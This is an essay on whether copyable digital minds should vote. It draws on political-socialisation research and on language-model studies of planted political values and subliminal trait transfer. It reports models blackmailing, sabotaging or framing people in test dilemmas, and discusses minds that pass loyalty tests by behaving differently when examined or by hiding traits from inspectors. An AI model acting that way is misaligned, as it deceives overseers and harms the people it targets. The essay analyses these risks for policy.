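Shulman and Bostrom argue that limits on copying need not discriminate against digital minds. They imagine that people could pour garden waste into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. They think human societies would then probably restrict how fast people could reproduce, because otherwise some people would create huge numbers of children they could not support, and the welfare system would soon go bankrupt. The law might require parents to post a bond covering the children's needs, or it might ration permits.

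They apply the same reasoning to people who can duplicate themselves, since elections might otherwise go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". They conclude that if such rules would be acceptable for humans with these abilities, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

The conclusion follows if the rules really would be acceptable for humans. Even if societies would adopt them, they might not be acceptable. India's government adopted coerced sterilisation in the 1970s, which was wrong. But a bond or a permit for using a reactor is much milder, and people could still have children in the ordinary way. A digital mind might have no other way to reproduce, so the same rule could restrict it more.

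Ordinary births are slow in two ways: a child takes eighteen years to reach voting age, and a mother can have only so many children. The reactor removes only the limit on numbers, a difference Shulman and Bostrom don't discuss. At one baby every five minutes, a reactor would produce about 105,000 a year, and 35 reactors would produce more babies than the whole United States did in 2025. Few people would think the eighteen-year delay made the reactors harmless, and there would still be good reason to restrict them.

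Shulman and Bostrom justify restricting the reactor by the cost of supporting the children. A billionaire could remove that objection by posting a bond for each of 100,000 babies, but the electoral objection would remain if he then raised them all in his own political movement. If an ageing country used the same reactors and placed the babies with couples of every political persuasion who wanted a child, the electorate would grow just as fast, but no party would have much reason to complain. The billionaire's project is worrying because one person decides both how many voters there will be and how they grow up.

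### A waiting period for digital minds

A legislature could try to restore the delay by making every digital mind wait eighteen years before voting. Waiting periods for new voters already exist. Most permanent residents of the United States must wait five years before they can apply for citizenship, and few people find this outrageous.

A party can also use such periods to its own advantage. In 1798 the Federalists, who controlled Congress, raised the residence requirement for citizenship from five years to fourteen, partly because immigrants tended to support Thomas Jefferson's party. Jefferson won the presidency anyway, and Congress restored the five-year rule in 1802.

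American courts have since become suspicious of attempts to deny residents the vote because they might vote as a bloc. Texas once barred members of the armed forces who had moved there from voting in its elections, arguing that soldiers from a large base could outvote the residents of a small town. In *Carrington v. Rash* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state may not deny the vote to people who really live there "because of the way they may vote". A waiting period before digital minds could vote would need a justification other than dislike of their opinions, such as the ease with which one designer can create them.

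Making copied minds wait eighteen years to vote would do some good. Legislators would have nine congressional elections' worth of time to change the rules on copying, and rivals could try to persuade the copies before they voted. Designers would also have less to gain from making copies, because the votes would arrive so much later. Presidents gain little from births for the same reason.

Suppose copies had to wait 18 years to vote, as children do, and in 2030 a company made 300 million copies of one mind. If their values did not change, everyone would know from 2030 who was going to win in 2048, when the copies could vote and would outnumber today's American electorate. Politicians who planned ahead would start courting the copies at once, while the existing majority would be tempted to extend the waiting period before it ended. The delay would restore time to respond, but the majority could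 not persuade the copies or have enough children to outvote them, so its only remaining response would be to change the rules.

Human children are future voters too, but they come from every group, and each year's new voters replace only a small part of the electorate. To imitate that pace, the law would need to limit how many digital minds can start voting each year. If it admitted 3.6 million a year, as many as there are births, and none of them died, they would number 236 million after about 65 years, which is as many as there are citizens of voting age today. A yearly limit would therefore delay a digital majority for decades but might not prevent one, and a single designer could still create all the digital minds admitted each year.

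It is also unclear whether to measure the waiting period by the calendar or by the digital mind's own experience. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human minds. A mind running a thousand times faster would experience eighteen years in less than a week, which would give everyone else almost no time. If the wait were eighteen calendar years, it would feel to the mind like 18,000. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises Bostrom and Shulman's proposals as too anthropomorphic, and a rule borrowed from human childhood is open to the same criticism.

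The wait would also be harder to justify to the minds themselves. Children can't vote largely because they are not mature enough, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind could be psychologically mature while very young. They also expect economic pressure to produce many minds with short lives. An owner who replaced its minds every two years would keep all of them from ever voting, even if it had no interest in politics.

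Copying creates another loophole. If a copy inherits the years its original has waited, a designer needs only one mind that has waited eighteen years to produce a million voters overnight. The law would therefore have to start a new wait for each copy, even though the copy remembers those years. A designer might also retrain the minds just before the wait ended. Bostrom and Shulman expect that people will be able to reprogram a digital mind's goals directly, so rivals could spend seventeen years persuading a million minds and the designer could reverse their views in an afternoon. To prevent this, the law would have to control changes to existing minds as well as the creation of new ones.

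## How closely children follow their parents' politics

Parents can talk politics at dinner and choose the school and the church, but they can't reprogram a child who disagrees with them, and the child may grow up to vote for the other side. Many people see no threat in large families because nobody knows how the children will turn out. Political scientists have spent sixty years checking how true that is, mostly by questioning parents and children separately and comparing their answers.

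### What passes down and what doesn't

The best-known American study began in 1965 with a national sample of 1,669 high-school seniors, along with their parents. Earlier researchers had often relied on people's memories of their parents' politics, which made families look more united than they were. M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi published the study's first results in 1968. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that a child's answer could be predicted exactly from the parent's, and 0 would mean that the parent's answer did not help predict the child's.

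| Subject | Correlation between parent and child |
|---|---|
| Which party they identify with | 0.47 |
| Whether Washington should integrate schools | 0.34 |
| Prayer in public schools | 0.29 |
| Whether an elected Communist may take office | 0.13 |
| Whether to allow speeches against religion | 0.05 |

About six in ten seniors shared their parent's broad affiliation, whether Democratic, Republican or independent. Fewer than one in ten identified with the opposite party. In most of the other families, either the parent or the child was an independent.

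*Politics Across Generations* (Jennings, Stoker and Bowers, 2001) followed the class of 1965 to about age 50. Class members' resemblance to their parents weakened between the ages of 18 and 26, then changed much less. At 50, they still showed clear traces of their parents' views on the subjects where the two had been closest in 1965, such as party and religion. On subjects where parents had made little impression by 1965, no delayed influence had appeared by middle age.

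By 1997 the seniors had children of their own, and 768 of those aged 15 or over returned questionnaires. These children resembled their parents politically about as much as the seniors had resembled theirs in 1965, even though family life and politics had changed a great deal. Parents were more likely to pass on their views when the family took an interest in politics, when they expressed those views clearly and consistently, and when both parents agreed. Children whose parents had not strongly influenced their views before they left home changed their opinions more often, especially in early adulthood.

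Large families therefore add more reliably to a party's support than to support for a particular policy. But the party may change its policies before the children vote. A high school senior who adopted her parents' party in 1965 and kept it was supporting whatever that party stood for by 1997.

### Knowing a parent's party and adopting it

Ojeda and Hatemi (2015), in *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, argue that agreement between parent and child doesn't prove that the parent passed on a party identification. For that to happen, the child must first perceive the parent's party correctly and then adopt it. They imagine Republican parents with two Republican children. The daughter knows how her parents vote and wants to be like them. The son thinks they are Democrats and becomes a Republican to defy them. Simply comparing the parents' party with the children's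 would count both children as cases of transmission.

To separate the two steps, Ojeda and Hatemi used two surveys in which children reported their parents' party as well as their own. In the first, from 1988, nearly everyone was white and the children were about 35 on average. The second, from 2006 and 2008, had children about ten years younger. Ojeda and Hatemi sorted everyone into Republicans, Democrats and people in neither party.

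| | Mothers, 1988 | Fathers, 1988 | Mothers, 2006–08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child knows the parent's party and shares it | 46.5% | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Child knows it but doesn't share it | 23.3% | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| Child is mistaken, and shares the party the parent supposedly has | 18.5% | 19.0% | 20.2% |
| Child is mistaken, and doesn't share that party either | 11.7% | 12.3% | 13.0% |

More than half of the children either misperceived their parent's party or rejected it, and misperception was at least as common as rejection. In 1988, about 30 percent of children were wrong about their mother's party, while 23 percent knew it and chose another. Two-thirds of those who knew their mother's party shared it.

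*The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization* (Hatemi and Ojeda 2020) repeated the analysis with three surveys and 4,852 parent-child pairs, and again found true transmission in less than half. Their correction to the paper (Hatemi and Ojeda 2022) identifies the third survey as the Youth-Parent Socialization Study, which began in 1965. So part of their disagreement with the older work is about how to interpret data from the same families.

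Learning a parent's party and adopting it also depend on different things. When a household talks about politics, the children are more likely to know their parents' party but no more likely to adopt it. Closeness to a parent makes children want to share the parent's party, but doesn't make them more likely to know which party that is. Children who are close to their parents but never hear them discuss politics can therefore adopt a party in the mistaken belief that their parents support it.

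### Nine in ten or fewer than half

Other surveys seem to contradict this. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children* reports a 2019 survey of 1,811 parent-teenager pairs. In it, 81 percent of Republican parents had a Republican teenager, and 89 percent of Democratic parents had a Democratic one.

Several differences in method explain most of the gap. Pew's teenagers were 13 to 17 and had not yet left home. Pew also counted people who leaned toward a party as members of it, which puts most people in one of two groups. A child answering at random would match a parent about half the time with two groups, but only about a third of the time with Ojeda and Hatemi's three.

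The percentage also depends on which teenagers are counted. In a Public Religion Research Institute survey reported by Deseret News, 87 percent of Republican teenagers and 86 percent of Democratic ones shared their parents' party. But only 22 percent of the teenagers were Republicans and 27 percent Democrats, so about 42 in every 100 teenagers were Republicans or Democrats who shared their parents' party.

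Adults follow their parents less closely than Pew's teenagers do. *Why Republican Parents Raise Democratic Daughters* (Cox 2024) describes a survey in which 62 percent of Americans whose parents always voted Democratic were Democrats themselves, and 57 percent of those whose parents always voted Republican were Republicans. When the parents had voted mostly for one party, the shares fell to 46 percent for Democrats and 43 percent for Republicans.

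Ojeda and Hatemi's table shows that agreement may have been higher than their headline suggests. Some of the 11.7 percent in the bottom row for 1988 mothers will have ended up in their mother's actual party by accident, like the defiant son. Total agreement was therefore between 46.5 and 58.2 percent, and the upper figure is close to what Jennings and Niemi found. Much of the supposed collapse in transmission comes from Ojeda and Hatemi's stricter definition. That definition is right for studying how children learn but too strict for predicting an election, because the son's Republican vote counts as much as his sister's.

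Families can also agree because they live in the same circumstances. Smith and Wang (2025), in *House party*, used Florida's 2014 voter register to find 224,271 homes containing both a voter aged 18 to 20 and one aged 35 to 60. Compared with homes where the middle-aged voters had no party, the youngest voter was about 20 points more likely to register as a Democrat if they were all Democrats, and 29 points more likely to register as a Republican if they were all Republicans. Where another voter aged 18 to 20 lived in the home, that person's party made nearly as much difference, although nobody supposes that 20-year-olds brought up their housemates. (The register doesn't show who is related to whom, so some of these people may be lodgers.)

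Race predicted the youngest voter's party better than either. That voter was about 50 percentage points more likely to be a Democrat if she was black than if she was white. After Smith and Wang controlled for the older adults' parties, the difference was still 29 points. Three generations of a black family may vote the same way because they all face the same choice between the same two parties. A forecaster can rely on that pattern whether or not the parents taught their children their politics.

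### Twins and adopted children

Some of the resemblance may be genetic. Researchers estimate how much by comparing identical twins, who share virtually all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that differ between people. If both kinds grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra political resemblance between identical twins must come from genes.

If identical twins' scores on a scale of conservatism correlate at 0.65 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.43, the gap of 0.22 reflects half of the genetic effect. Doubling it means that genes account for 44 percent of the variation in scores. The upbringing and surroundings that twins share account for the rest of the resemblance between identical twins, which is 0.65 − 0.44, or 21 percent of the variation. The remaining 35 percent comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including errors in the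 survey.

In 2005 the political scientists John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing found similar results for Americans' political opinions taken together. For party affiliation, they found that genes accounted for only about 14 percent of the variation and shared surroundings for about 41 percent. Parents apparently pass on their party affiliation mainly through the home, and their general outlook partly through their genes.

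The main weakness of twin studies is their assumption that identical and fraternal twins have equally similar surroundings. Identical twins are more likely to have the same friends and to stay in close touch as adults. If this makes their politics more alike, the studies overestimate the influence of genes.

Adoption studies avoid this problem, because adoptive parents share a home with the child but not genes. Emily Willoughby and colleagues compared adoptive and biological families in 2021, when the children were in their thirties on average, and found that both genes and upbringing mattered. Genes had the most influence on religiousness and social liberalism, while the parents' home had the most on overall political orientation and attitudes to equality. But agencies screen adoptive parents, so adoptive homes vary less than homes in general, and the studies may underestimate the effect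 of a very unusual home.

Genes don't give parents any more control. Each child gets a new mixture of the parents' genes, so even if a couple brought up six children identically, the children would still differ from one another.

### The Haredim and the Amish

Children in some communities are far more predictable than these American averages suggest, especially among Haredim in Israel and the Amish in North America.

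In Pew's 2014–15 survey of Israel, about 94 percent of adults who had grown up Haredi were still Haredi. Other estimates suggest that around one in seven leave. Both retention rates are far above break-even, which is about 45 percent at present family sizes, and the losses would barely slow the community's growth. Haredim would make up about 21 percent of the next generation with 94 percent retention and about 19 percent if one in seven left, compared with 22 percent if nobody left.

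Most of those who stay also vote with the community. In Modi'in Illit, an almost entirely Haredi town, the two Haredi parties regularly win more than 90% of the vote.

Around 85 to 90 percent of Amish children join the church as adults, and the strictest congregations tend to keep the most. Each young person decides whether to join by being baptized, usually between 18 and 22. But the Amish are much less useful to a political party than Haredim. When Republicans courted them in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, in 2004, only about 13 percent of eligible Amish voted. At those rates, 1,000 Amish children would become about 870 Amish adults, who would cast about 110 votes in an election.

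By comparison, Pew Research Center found in 2015 that 79 percent of Americans raised Protestant were still Protestant, and 62 percent of those raised Catholic were still Catholic. Parents' effort doesn't seem to explain much of the difference between groups. Seventy percent of white evangelical parents thought it very or extremely important that their children share their views on religion, compared with 8 percent of parents with no religion. Yet 80 percent of evangelical parents had evangelical teenagers, and 86 percent of parents with no religion had teenagers with none. Separate schooling and the difficulty of leaving are more likely to be what sets Haredim and the Amish apart.

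### One child and a thousand

Suppose that each of 1,000 children has a 70 percent chance of staying with the parents' party, and that each decides independently. Nobody can say what a particular child will do. But about 700 will stay, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from that, is

√(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 14.5

Nineteen times out of twenty, the total will be between about 670 and 730. With a million children, the typical error is 458 children, or less than 0.05 percentage points. Life insurers use the same arithmetic to predict how many of their customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

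The couple in Bloomingburg with six children can't know how their children will vote. If each child has a 70 percent chance of voting as the parents do, the chance that all six will is only 12 percent. This uncertainty may be part of why the family seems so harmless. A party whose supporters include 100,000 such couples can plan with confidence, because it can expect about 420,000 of their 600,000 children to vote as their parents do.

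The 300 children who leave limit the party's gain, but it hardly matters that no one can predict which 300 they will be. The gain also depends on where they go. The parents' party leads among the 1,000 children by 400 if all 300 join the rival party, and by 700 if they divide evenly between the two parties. The 1965 study suggests that an even split is closer to the truth, since few seniors had crossed to the opposite party.

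Children don't decide independently, which is a good objection to this calculation. Cox found that 67 percent of young men with Republican parents were Republicans, but only 44 percent of young women were. At those rates, 1,000 children of Republicans, with equal numbers of sons and daughters, would include 555 Republicans, compared with 670 if daughters followed their parents as often as sons did. The difference of 115 is about eight times the typical error in the calculation above.

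Those daughters had shared reasons to leave the party. Cox suggests several, including its position on abortion, its attitude to gay and transgender people, and Donald Trump's behaviour toward women. Few forecasters in the late 1990s, when many of these women were born, could have foreseen all of these reasons.

To allow for this, treat the retention rate itself as uncertain. Say it averages 70 percent but typically turns out ten points higher or lower, because of events that affect everyone. If n is the number of children, r the average rate and σ its standard deviation, the typical error in the total becomes

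√(n·(r(1 − r) − σ²) + n²σ²)

For 1,000 children, the typical error is about 101 instead of 14.5. Averaging over a larger group doesn't remove it, because all the members live through the same events. For a million children, it is about 100,000, which is still ten percentage points.

Real elections involve a lot of this shared uncertainty, and it gives defenders of births a better argument than each child's freedom to reject her parents' politics. A party that encouraged its supporters to have more children would be betting on its own reputation in twenty or thirty years, and rivals who can damage that reputation have a reason to keep trying.

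But uncertainty about retention doesn't reduce the party's expected gain. If retention is equally likely to be 60 or 80 percent, the party keeps an average of 700 children out of 1,000, the same as if the rate were known to be 70 percent. The risk of a worse result may deter a cautious schemer, but it gives a patient one with several chances no reason to hold back.

The Haredi case is also a problem for the view that parents are entitled to add voters because children are unpredictable. On that view, a Haredi couple's seventh child should trouble Israelis more than a secular couple's third, and there would be some reason for the law to treat the two differently. A defender can reply that laws have to be general, and that children are unpredictable enough on average to justify one rule for every family. This is reasonable, but the defender still has to explain why the state shouldn't make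 an exception for families whose children are easy to predict. Most people would say that officials shouldn't sort families by their opinions, and that reason would apply equally if every child were predictable.

### Does an unpredictable voter judge for herself?

The unpredictability of children's politics might matter more for what it shows about the voter than for its effect on vote totals. In Penn State's *Children don't necessarily follow in their parents' political footsteps*, Peter Hatemi said that children "are not simply carbon copies of their parents". A daughter might reject her parents' party, perhaps because she weighs things up for herself, and someone who does that deserves a vote whoever raised her.

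The evidence on transmission gives only limited support to this. Ojeda and Hatemi describe children as active participants who evaluate what they learn, but their definition of agency includes differences in perception that are often unconscious. Nearly a third of the children in their surveys didn't know their parents' party, so they can hardly have considered and rejected it. Others may adopt a party to please or annoy a parent. The people in the 1965 study who left home without a strong parental imprint later had less stable opinions, which could equally be a sign of an open mind or of not caring much.

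Voters can easily be unpredictable without using any judgement. A company could make a million copies of a digital mind and use a random number generator to give 70 percent of them a fixed loyalty to one party and 30 percent to another. Before the draw, nobody could predict how any particular copy would vote, even though none of the copies would have thought about which party to support.

Being predictable also doesn't show that a person hasn't thought. We can safely predict that almost every American would vote against bringing back slavery, and they have excellent reasons. A 20-year-old Amish woman who has considered leaving and decides to be baptised has made a judgement, even though a statistician could have put the odds at about seven to one in favour of baptism.

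A better test is whether voters would change their minds if they had good reason to. Philosophers who write about free will call this being responsive to reasons. It is hard to test in a single person, but groups offer some evidence. Republicans' daughters left the party in larger numbers than their brothers, and its positions on abortion affect them more directly, so their leaving looks much more like judgement than random departures would. This isn't proof. Among these daughters, 37 percent of those with degrees were still Republicans, against 65 percent of those who hadn't been to a four-year college. Cox also thinks graduates' politics change when they move to liberal cities, and people can absorb their neighbours' opinions as unthinkingly as their parents'.

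A thought experiment in the philosopher Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) gives a stronger example of how a choice can be predictable and still rest on a person's own judgement. Diana is a goddess in a universe where the laws of nature and its present state fix everything that will happen. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, so she assembles, atom by atom, a fertilised egg that will grow into Ernie, a man who will bring it about. Ernie has ordinary human abilities. He deliberates rationally, concludes that the act is best and does it.

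Mele uses the story to ask whether Ernie acts freely. If the act is a vote, Ernie has judged for himself by any ordinary test, and he would have decided differently if the reasons had been different. Many people will still feel that something is wrong with the election. Ernie differs from the other voters because Diana chose him, out of all the people she could have made, for how he would vote. His predictability can't be the problem, since she could foresee every other voter's choice just as well. Parents can't choose among possible children by how they will vote.

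## How precisely a designer can set a digital mind's values

A designer could produce a voter like Ernie without Diana's foresight by making several minds, seeing how each one votes, and keeping one that votes as intended. How hard this would be depends on how reliably training produces the values a designer wants. The best available evidence comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. That evidence is useful whether or not these models are minds or should vote.

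### How training shapes a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine which words it produces in response to other words. In pretraining, a computer runs the model on a huge amount of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. By the end, the model can continue a socialist pamphlet as fluently as a libertarian one.

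Fine-tuning then makes some responses more likely than others. Developers may train the model on examples of good answers, or on pairs of answers with the better one marked. In reinforcement learning, they have it attempt tasks and strengthen whatever led to high scores. Changing every weight takes a lot of computing power, so researchers often keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of extra ones, a method called LoRA. The result is a computer file, and anyone who has it can run as many copies as their hardware allows.

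### Moving a model's politics

A designer can easily make a model give a chosen answer to a chosen political question, which *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) calls trivial. A better measure of a designer's power is whether training on some questions changes the model's answers to others.

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of two small models on statements from English-language party manifestos. For each side, they turned 5,000 statements into 20,000 training examples that paired the answer they wanted with the opposite one. They tested the models on 239 statements from European websites that match voters with parties. On most issues the answers moved in the intended direction, in German, French, Spanish and Italian as well as English, although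 all the training was in English. The shift to the right was larger, which Weeber and colleagues attribute to the models' leaning left at the start.

The training had less effect on the models' longer writing. When the researchers asked for opinionated summaries of issues such as privatisation, even the versions trained to lean right mostly leaned left, though less than before training. A ballot paper is more like the first test, where the training worked better.

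Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on different answers to the same economics questions. One version learned from answers that favoured free markets and the other from left-leaning answers, all in dry academic prose. The researchers needed only 200 examples, none of which mentioned a party or a politician. They then asked about other subjects and had a judge model score the replies from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more left-wing replies.

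On average, training on left-leaning economics raised the score by 0.168, and training on right-leaning economics lowered it by 0.186. The shift extended to criminal justice, the environment and even holiday plans. The model trained on right-leaning economics also became slightly more likely to choose right over left in questions about physical directions, which looks more like a loose association between words than a political philosophy.

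A company could cause such a shift by accident. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, moved GPT-4.1 left by 0.152, nearly as much as the left-leaning economics did.

The researchers controlled the direction of the shift much better than its size. The same economics data moved Gemma-3, a smaller Google model, by only 0.09 to the left and 0.04 to the right. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary chatbot data, GPT-4.1 kept about half of its leftward shift and much less of its rightward one. A supposedly balanced set of economics answers also moved it to the right. Some replies went further than a party would want, such as when the left-trained model was asked to make the case for revolution and wrote favourably about political violence.

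Someone who runs a model can also change its politics without retraining it. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that altering the output of selected internal components while models were running shifted their answers in several languages.

Designers might use the same control to make minds that resemble the public. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with Llama 3.1, a small open model. The researchers used language models to simulate an assembly of American citizens, based on profiles from census data, and collected their preferences between various outcomes. Fine-tuning raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions from 73.2 percent to 90.6 percent.

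Giving every digital mind the public's most common views would be unfair, because the copies would all vote the same way. If the public split 55 to 45 on a question, the digital vote would be unanimous for the majority's side. To preserve the balance of opinion, a designer would have to reproduce citizens' disagreements as well as their most common views.

### Traits that pass between models

Companies increasingly train models on text that other models have written, and some traits pass along with it even when the text has nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how the experiment works:

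1. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
3. They throw out every reply that contains anything except numbers.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on what is left.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it may say cats.

A teacher model can pass a trait involving cats to a student model through training data that has no visible mention of cats. This transfer is most consistent when both models come from the same original model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), although a trait can pass between different models if the training text covers a wide enough range of subjects.

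A student model can also pick up its teacher's preference from scores instead of numbers the teacher wrote, as it did in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the teacher only scored the student's attempts. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the teacher on a different model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that a student could acquire a stronger preference for a related colour than for the one its teacher preferred.

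Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a trait through ten generations of models. They fine-tuned three copies of a model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy as a student on the numbers each one produced, and repeated the process until each line had ten generations of students. When asked to choose an animal, the original teachers mentioned owls in every reply, the first students in 55.6 percent of replies, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. The model without fine-tuning never mentioned owls in 300 replies.

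A political movement that lost its members' children at that rate would struggle to sustain itself. Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, and usually weakened or vanished if the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those used in training. The models in these experiments passed on a liking for animals and colours, which may be easier to transmit than loyalty to a party.

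A designer who wants a new digital mind to have the same values as an existing one doesn't need subliminal learning, because copying the file preserves every weight. Subliminal learning matters more as a source of values that nobody chose. If a company trained its digital minds on another company's output, they might pick up political leanings without either company knowing.

### Where training misses

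Training can also change a model's politics in ways its designers did not predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to support teams from the American South and another to support teams from coastal states. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both versions changed their answers, but usually in similar ways and with no clear partisan direction. For example, the original model almost always rated gay marriage 9 out of 9, while both new versions sometimes rated it 1. When Terry asked them to explain such answers, they often contradicted themselves or produced nonsense, so the training may have damaged the model as well as changed its opinions.

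Terry used fewer than 100 short examples for each version, and a company would take more care. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Claude's maker, Anthropic, reports tests of models in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 percent of cases.

Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas with well-behaved responses reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15 percent. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Another set of examples, in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice, worked as well as the best of the sets that resembled the test, with about 1/28 as much text.

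The advice examples also improved the model's behaviour outside the test more than close imitations of the test did. Training on the imitations improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, scored close to zero for blackmail but still misbehaved far more often than later models did in situations unlike its training.

Broader training gave better results, but not complete control. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. In the best version, blackmail fell from 65 percent to 19 percent. In related experiments, the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model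 behave as its developers intend, often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

So a designer may get more than intended, as Graham and colleagues did, or less, as Anthropic did. Either would be a serious problem for a company that wanted a mind to behave well in every situation it might meet. Someone who only wanted votes would have a much easier task, because they would know the form of the ballot in advance and there would be only a few possible answers. Training that worked on a mock ballot and nowhere else might be enough for a party, though it would be a failure for Anthropic.

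Setting a digital mind's values is harder if the designer wants it to support certain policies rather than a particular party. A referendum in twenty years may concern something nobody has thought of yet. A mind trained to support lower taxes might have no settled view on it, or one the designer didn't expect.

### Ten attempts and one success

Suppose that each attempt to train a loyal voter succeeds 30 percent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten will succeed is

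1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The designer can test all ten minds, pick one that works and copy it a million times. The first success would take just over three attempts on average.

A designer can copy a mind whose training succeeded, so the training's success rate has almost no effect on the number of loyal voters. If human children adopted their parents' politics 30 percent of the time, 1,000 children would include about 300 loyal voters. If a training method succeeded just as rarely, the designer could still make 1,000 copies of one successful mind, and all of them would start out loyal. In the share formula, that is a retention rate of 100 percent, which even Haredi parents do not achieve.

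If digital minds have a claim to vote, they may also have a claim not to be deleted, in which case the designer could not discard the failures. But the law could protect all nine and give each a vote without much affecting the result, because they would be voting against a million.

Researchers already choose among models in this way for ordinary reasons. Vo and colleagues trained eight owl-loving teacher models with the same method but different random starting points. Six did the number task fairly well, while the other two wrote so much stray text that the filter removed about 98 percent of their output. The researchers followed the descendants of three teachers for ten generations, and they had picked two of those three because more of their output passed the filter.

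Software can also do much of the searching. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, one at a time. Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained the models. For all ten, it found changes that improved scores on the chosen tests without making the models less capable. A designer could use a similar process to train a mind to score well on a test of how it votes.

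The figure of 97 percent assumes that the attempts are independent, and they might not be. Suppose there is an even chance that the designer's approach will never work and an even chance that it works 60 percent of the time. The average success rate is still 30 percent, but ten attempts now have only a 50 percent chance of producing a success, because if the approach is wrong, they all fail. After ten failures, though, a sensible designer would try another approach, which parents with ten grown children can't do.

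### Passing the test by mistake

The argument also assumes that the designer can tell whether a digital mind has the intended values. Political questionnaires are a poor way to check. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) compared 2,693 sets of results from language models and found that prompt wording and fine-tuning both significantly affected the scores.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire on 75 policy questions, and they tended to agree more with politicians on the left. He then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, and their questionnaire answers did not predict their votes. Two of the models voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. A party that chose its digital voters by questionnaire could end up with a bloc that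 opposed most proposals, including the party's own.

A designer could avoid that mistake by testing minds on realistic ballots. A mind could still pass by luck, or because it behaved differently during the test. This risk grows when successes are rare, because the designer has to test more failures to find a success. In the table, the test passes every real success but also one failure in 100.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Attempts needed for a 97% chance of a success | Share of minds passing the test that are real successes |
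|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 98% |
| 10% | 34 | 92% |
| 1% | 349 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 3,505 | 9% |

If 30 percent of attempts to set a mind's values succeed, the designer can trust the test, but if only 0.1 percent succeed, ten of every eleven minds that pass lack the intended values. A second test would remove most of those minds if its errors were independent of the first test's, but a mind that could tell a test from an election might pass both. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published its blackmail test, so that the models could not already know about it. Designers would have to keep taking that kind of precaution, which would be harder if minds remembered earlier tests.

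Imperfect tests would also hamper anyone trying to stop the designer, such as an election authority that examines digital minds for planted loyalties before letting them vote. The tenth-generation models in the owl experiment show how such an examination could fail. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions from the start of the conversation, these models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still pointed in the owl direction on every question. The researchers could see this because they knew which trait they were looking for and had other owl-loving models to compare, whereas an official would have to guess what a designer had hidden.

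Reading the training data might not help either. Graham and colleagues checked their economics answers by hand and ran them through OpenAI's moderation system, which flagged none of them. A rule against training digital minds on party propaganda would have allowed them all. Reading what the minds write may also become less useful. Lindsey reports concern that more of the models' thinking now happens outside their written reasoning, and Anthropic's researchers are developing ways to inspect the internal activity directly.

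### A million copies with the same flaw

Copies are identical only when they are made. If copies can learn, one that works in a hospital and one that works for a bank may come to different conclusions about health spending. If each of a million copies independently had a 10 percent chance of leaving the party before the election, about 900,000 would remain loyal, and that number would typically vary by only about 300.

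Copies are much less likely than human siblings to change independently. They start with the same weights, so an argument that persuades one has a good chance of persuading the rest. At the extreme, there is a 10 percent chance that all million leave together, and otherwise none do. The average is still 900,000 votes, but the typical error is 300,000, a thousand times larger than if the copies changed independently.

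Even without learning anything new, identical models can behave very differently in different settings. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student model learned a preference for wolves from numbers while its opening instructions called it ChatGPT, created by OpenAI. It mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its replies under those instructions, but in only 0.9 percent when the instructions called it Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Such a preference is probably much shallower than a considered political belief. But if a digital mind's vote depended on its opening instructions anything like this much, whoever wrote them could decide how a million copies voted.

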